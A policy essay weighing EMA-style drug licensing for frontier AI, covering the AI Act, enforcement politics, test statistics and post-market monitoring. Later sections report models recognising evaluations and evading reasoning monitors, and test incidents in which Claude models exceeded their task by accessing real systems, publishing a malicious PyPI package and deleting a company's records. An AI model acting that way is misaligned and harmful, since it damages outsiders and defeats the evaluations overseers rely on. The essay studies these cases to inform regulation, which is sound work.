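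If a provider later makes a substantial change that it did not foresee in the first assessment, it has to assess the system again. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) suggest adopting a practice from medicine. The provider would submit a plan of the changes it expects, regulators would evaluate the plan before the product went on sale, and changes that followed the plan would need no new assessment. This would suit software that its maker updates every few weeks, but Novelli and colleagues concede that it can't cover unplanned changes.

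The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers can contest the classification, and Novelli and colleagues expect some to do so to delay the stricter duties. Novelli and colleagues also consider the threshold increasingly out of date, since smaller models keep getting more capable.

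A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider does not need the Commission's approval to release the model, and may do so without waiting for a reply.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities oversee most high-risk systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this arrangement a hybrid model. The Act lets the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). These powers took effect only in August 2026. The EU can therefore take a dangerous model off the market, as it can a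 medicine, but no European authority has to judge the evidence before the first sale.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to make it simpler to apply. It aimed to put the AI Office in charge of many more systems, including those built on general-purpose models and those embedded in very large platforms and search engines. It also provides for an EU-level regulatory sandbox, which the Office is to open from 2028. Both changes make oversight more centralised, as the EU did for medicines in 1995, but neither adds an approval step.

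Conformity assessment works well when legislators know in advance what a safe product looks like. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the EU adopted the AI Act before AI agents, which pursue complex goals with little human oversight, came into wide use. They think the Act faces significant obstacles in regulating these agents. An approval authority can ask new questions about a new kind of product without waiting for new legislation, but developers then know less about what they will have to prove.

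### What choosing the EMA over the FDA would change

Unlike the FDA, which employs its own reviewers and makes its own decisions for one country, EMA draws most of its assessors from national agencies, leaves the decision to the Commission, and serves 27 countries. An AI licensing system based on the European model would share all three features, and each would cause some problems.

National medicines authorities had been assessing applications under European law for about thirty years before EMA opened, so the new agency could borrow their experienced assessors. Zenner and Koomen write that most member states lack the expertise even for their supervisory duties under the AI Act. The Commission also has a staffing gap of 76% for supervising the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. A European AI licensing body would probably have to hire its own assessors at first,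 much as the FDA does.

The EMA model would still have an advantage over how Europe supervises technology companies today, because a company could not choose its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. Under EU data protection law, the authority of the country where a company has its main European base usually takes the lead. For most large American platforms that is Ireland, whose regulator critics regard as under-resourced and too lenient. At the EMA, the rapporteur can come from any member state.

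The EMA gives a scientific opinion on a medicine, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. This separation matters for AI licensing because the *Meroni* judgment still restricts how much discretion an EU agency may have, although a 2014 judgment on the EU's securities regulator relaxed the rule for powers that the law defines precisely. Deciding whether the benefits of a general-purpose model outweigh its risks would take a great deal of discretion. The safest design under the present treaties would therefore be for an agency to advise and the Commission to decide. An independent European agency that licensed models itself might well need a treaty change.

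However, the Commission also negotiates trade and security with the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Zenner and Koomen say the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, cites reports from the same year that the trade commissioner had lobbied to delay a penalty against Google.

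Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, uses a small game to explain the problem. Suppose that the EU gains B by enforcing a rule against an American company and loses D if the United States starts a trade war, and that D is larger than B. The EU's payoffs are then:

| | No US tariff | US tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | B | B − D |
| EU does not enforce | 0 | −D |

The EU gains B by enforcing, whether or not the United States imposes a tariff. But suppose the United States credibly commits to impose a tariff that does D in harm to the EU if and only if the EU enforces. Enforcing then yields B − D, which is negative, and not enforcing yields 0, so the EU does not enforce. An agency responsible only for the rule would ignore D and enforce anyway, which also makes the threat less useful.

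Refusing a licence to a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine, since it would close the whole European market to it. Under a system like the EMA's, the Commission would face that pressure, but it could not yield quietly because it would have to justify any departure from the scientific opinion. The FDA both assesses drugs and decides whether to approve them, and it is also exposed to politics because the US president appoints its commissioner.

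Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, but considers a separate one unsuitable for the AI Act for now. In March 2026 it wrote that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had enforced any of these laws incorrectly, though it noted that a failure to act is hard to prove.

A single licence for 27 countries would give the authority leverage that no member state has alone. AI Now argues that the FDA's strength comes from its control of access to the market, whereas large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Mistakes would also do more harm, since a wrong refusal would deprive the whole Union of a useful model. With medicines, health systems and doctors can limit the damage from a wrong approval by declining to pay for the drug or prescribe it. AI Now calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence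 and finds their counterparts in AI much less developed.

In the United States, a company also needs the FDA's agreement before it tests a new drug on people, and *Safe before sale* lists this among the features worth copying. In the EU, national authorities and ethics committees authorise clinical trials, and the centralised procedure starts only when the company applies to sell the medicine. Salvador's training authorisation and Amodei's power to block training therefore have a rough precedent at the FDA but none in EMA's procedure. A European licence that covered training would need another authority, or wider powers for the same one.

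### The case against licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whose critique AI Now reprints, say licensing would lead to "technological stagnation" and end the United States' lead in computing. Their argument depends on the benefits people lose when an authority delays a product or a developer never builds it. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited, whereas the victims of a harmful product that an authority approved can often be identified.

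Other critics worry about who would benefit from the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge here is that established companies want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, although the term normally means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. The suspicion is not far-fetched, since Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

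Supporters of licensing concede part of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects high compliance costs to favour large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users. AI Now says that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition between drug companies. But whether a rule is good doesn't depend on the motives of the people who propose it. A threshold that covered only the most expensive models would exempt most start-ups, at least until they tried to compete at the frontier. Amodei's waiting period would apply to the company with the strongest model, which could easily be his own in late 2026.

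Stahl and colleagues identify another risk, that an official body may give false assurance. The public takes a licence as a sign that somebody competent has checked the product. If the available tests are poor, people may trust a licensed model more than the evidence justifies, and more than they would trust an unlicensed one.

Transparency laws avoid that problem because they don't certify anything. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It costs much less than a licensing system and doesn't delay releases, but it relies on others to act on what companies disclose.

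Examiners working inside an AI company see more than a published report contains. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, which let the company redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. An examiner inside the company can follow a model during training, when a licensing authority might still be waiting for the dossier. But these examiners are there only with the companies' agreement and cannot stop a release, whereas a bank examiner reports to a supervisor who can issue orders.

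Any American licensing bill would need the signature of President Trump, who told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His opposition remains an obstacle, although the newsletter Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely after that month's midterm elections.

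## Testing the analogy: an AI model put through the procedure

Suppose that a European authority used the centralised procedure for AI, and a developer applied for a licence to release a new frontier model across the Union. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well the methods of drug regulation would suit such a product. They write mainly about the FDA, but they count the EMA among the dozens of regulators that now work the same way, so most of their argument carries over. In their account, approval regulation of medicines rests on six conditions:

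- The regulator can identify the product, which for drugs is mainly the molecule.
- It can identify the firms that develop such products.
- Tests exist that can find the risks and measure them.
- The regulator can see whether a firm has run the required tests.
- It can see whether a firm is developing a product at all.
- The structure of the industry and institutions such as the medical profession make all this easier.

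They find frontier AI a weak fit for licensing because the product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms or even list them all, the harms may spread, and many actors share the work of building and deploying a system. They think the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing and limits on development and deployment, and, perhaps most important, the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't rule out licensing, because new policies or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions.

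### A product that keeps changing

A marketing authorisation covers a medicine with a fixed substance, strength and method of manufacture. EU law sorts later changes by their likely effect. A company can make a trivial change, such as a new company address, and tell the regulator afterwards. It gives notice of a somewhat larger change and waits 30 days. A major change, such as using the medicine for a new disease, needs another CHMP assessment, usually of 60 or 90 days. A new strength or a new way of giving the medicine needs an application much like the original one.

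People other than the developer make many of the changes to an AI model, and even a small change can matter a great deal. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can alter a model's behaviour and capabilities, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, can alter the risk without changing the model. A business that builds the model into its own product may do both, usually with less expertise than the developer and less information about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar problem in the AI Act, which rests on the unstated assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

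The change plan that Novelli and colleagues borrow from medicine would cover the updates a developer can foresee. An authority could also grade changes by their effect on test results, and treat any change that increases a dangerous capability as major, however small the edit. Most businesses that adapt a developer's model could not afford to repeat the tests for each update, though the developer could.

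Customisation also makes reports harder to combine statistically. The EMA can add up reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance, but reports about a model that hundreds of companies have customised concern hundreds of slightly different products.

### No stated use and no agreed benefit

Eisai won approval for lecanemab by narrowing its stated use, but the developer of a general-purpose model could not do the same because the model has no stated use. Doctors do prescribe medicines for uses outside the authorisation, but they have medical training and are liable for what they prescribe, whereas people using a chatbot choose the use themselves, without going through a professional.

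One solution is to license each high-risk application separately, as AI Now prefers. Another is to classify the model by the worst things people could do with it, as developers already do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Such a classification gives an authority something to assess, but it covers only the risks.

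A developer might offer the model's time horizon as evidence of benefit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model should succeed half the time. Drug regulators would call this a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result people care about. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields regulators now approve most or all new drugs on the basis of surrogates. Ocaliva was approved this way, and the later trial did not show a benefit.

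METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. Models score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A licensing authority would do better to ask for trials in which some people do their ordinary work with the model and others without it. Such trials could be much quicker than most drug trials.

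Weighing benefit against risk would still be harder for an AI model than for a medicine. A patient who takes a drug bears most of its risk and gets most of its benefit, whereas someone defrauded with a model's help gets nothing from it. The authority would therefore have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

### What clean test runs would prove

Say the developer submits 10,000 test runs in which the model never did anything harmful. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people gave the model 100 million tasks a day, that would allow up to 30,000 harmful runs a day. The developer could lower the limit to 1 in 10 million with 30 million runs without harm, which is far more feasible with software than with patients. An authority could also repeat the tests itself, which EMA's assessors cannot do with a trial.

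The rule works only for harms that testers would recognise. Doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and know which tests reveal it and what it can lead to. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with regulators' pre-2008 stress tests of financial institutions, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Let s be the share of real use that the tests don't resemble, and q the rate of harm there. If p is the rate on work like the tests, the overall rate is:

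(1 − s)p + sq

Clean runs limit p but not q. If s is 1% and q is 10%, the model causes harm about once in 1,000 uses, even if p is zero and the developer has run a billion tests. One small example of the gap is an experiment, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

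A medicine cannot detect that it is in a trial, but an AI model may. Suppose the model recognises a share r of its n tests and always behaves well in those. Only n(1 − r) runs then count as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the highest rate of harm that fits a clean record is about 3/(n(1 − r)). For 10,000 clean runs:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs that count as evidence | Highest rate of harm that still fits |
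|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 90% | 1,000 | about 1 in 330 |
| 99% | 100 | about 1 in 33 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit |

Nobody knows r for a real model. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task "metagaming", and warns that during training this may stop appearing legibly in the written reasoning. So a tester who finds fewer signs of recognition can't conclude that r has fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

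Testers can make their tests more realistic, study the model's internal workings, or release it to a small group and watch what happens. These methods would each help an authority, but none would give it a value for r.

### How far the field would move during the review

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 109 days. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/109) over d days, or about 3.8 over the CHMP's current limit of 210 days.

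| Period | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated assessment | 150 | 2.6-fold |
| CHMP limit from December 2028 | 180 | 3.1-fold |
| CHMP limit now | 210 | 3.8-fold |
| Validation to opinion, with usual clock-stops | 330 | 8-fold |
| One year | 365 | 10-fold |

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put growth over 210 days between about 3.3-fold and 4.4-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Naam also finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR predicted, so the table may exaggerate how fast models become more useful.

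These figures describe the best models in the field. The model under review stays the same, and its developer would probably have a better one by the time of the opinion. The tests can also go out of date. Eisai could use the same dementia scale throughout its trial, but METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and has since had to use harder tasks.

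Phased review would shorten the wait, because assessors could read training records and early results as they arrived, but it could not eliminate the wait. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated.

Some advocates of licensing see the delay as an advantage. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown to give safety research time to catch up. But a licence required only for release would not slow development. A developer could use its unlicensed model to build the next one, and the gap between the developer's private models and those the public can examine would grow.

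### Harm before the application

Far more people are exposed to a medicine once it is sold than during testing, so it makes sense to require authorisation before sale. An AI model, however, can harm outsiders before its developer applies for authorisation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In their prompts, the models were told to retrieve a secret from a target machine and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

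In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

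Anthropic regularly runs such tests before release, and a licensing authority would require similar ones. The danger would remain even if a public body ran them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

The PyPI case also complicates the problem of test recognition, because Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation when they were real. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that the setting was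 simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what their lower rate implies for the real world.

At this stage, medicine requires a separate permission for each clinical trial. An AI permit could cover large training runs, dangerous tests and use inside the company. Before granting one, inspectors could check that the test environment is cut off from the internet, that somebody is monitoring the model, and that the developer has a rule for stopping.

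A duty to report would not be enough without monitoring. In EU drug trials, the company must report an unexpected serious reaction within 15 days of learning of it, or 7 days if it is fatal or life-threatening. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents in August, though it had happened in January, so a 15-day limit would have started seven months after the incident.

Carpenter and Ezell add another reason to regulate early. A drug that fails its trials endangers almost nobody, but an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. Large training runs are hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power, and this would help an authority enforce a permit. But cheaper training would let smaller, less visible organisations build such models, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

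### Reports, causes and recalls

A doctor can report a suspected side effect with little more than details of the patient, the medicine and the reaction. A useful report about an AI model would also need the exact version, its instructions and tools, the safeguards in force and a log of what it did. Usually only the developer or the business that deployed the model has all this information, so they would have to file most of the reports, much as drug companies must pass on reports about their own products. Victims should be able to report too, although a company that finds an intruder in its database may not know that an AI model was responsible.

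With a full log, investigators could study cause by running the same case again with one detail changed, as Anthropic did, which no drug assessor can do. From the logs, they could also see how often people used the model without harm, which EudraVigilance cannot show for a medicine. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none as severe as the four.

Even so, the cause of an incident can be hard to establish. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the events to misconfigured test environments. Both explanations are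 partly right, so an authority that recorded only the misconfiguration would tell developers to fix their networks and miss a fault in the models.

If the authority withdrew the licence, the effect would depend on how the developer had released the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off everywhere within hours, faster than any recall of tablets from pharmacies. If the company has published the weights, people can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The authority could order the official download closed, but it could not remove existing copies, which do not run out or expire as medicines in patients' homes eventually do.

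An authority could treat publishing the weights as a separate step and allow it only after the model has been used for a period on the developer's own computers. Researchers are also working on models that resist harmful modification. Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how far such methods can help.

### A conditional licence

Because no one can prove much before release, an authority might grant a temporary licence and require more data. Such a licence would suit AI in one respect, because a widely used model generates data within days. The developer could begin with a limited number of users and add more as evidence came in, without having to recruit patients for a placebo-controlled trial.

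The EU's conditions for medicines would need changing, though. A conditional medicine must meet an unmet need, and a model only slightly better than its licensed rivals would not do so. A conditional AI licence would also have to last months at most. The conditional medicines that had moved to a standard authorisation by 2016 took four years on average, enough time for more than 13 doublings of METR's time horizon.

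The poor record on follow-up data is a warning, and it extends beyond Translarna. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up commitments attached to drugs that the US FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments and submitted another 8 for review.

Revoking an old licence would put little pressure on an AI developer, which would soon replace the model anyway. An AI authority could apply more pressure by refusing to consider a developer's next model until the developer had delivered the data it owed on the last one. Carpenter and Ezell write that drug companies behave well in front of the regulator because their profits depend on getting the next product approved. This threat might work better for AI than for medicines because AI developers release new models so often.

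### Who would do the reviewing

An authority would need people who could judge all this evidence, and they are already scarce. The task could become as large as bank supervision. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners in US government agencies at more than 60,000 in 2022.

Outside evaluators have much of the expertise but depend on the companies' cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A drug company can only propose removals from EMA's public report, and EMA decides whether to accept them.

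Fees would threaten the authority's independence more than they threaten EMA's, because EMA collects them from hundreds of companies and only a handful of developers build frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell think a small number of firms makes approval regulation easier, because the regulator can keep track of them all. But if fees from those few firms paid for the authority, losing one applicant could cost it a large part of its budget. The EU could instead charge every large developer a yearly levy, whether or not it applied for a licence. It already charges the largest online platforms a yearly levy to pay for their supervision.
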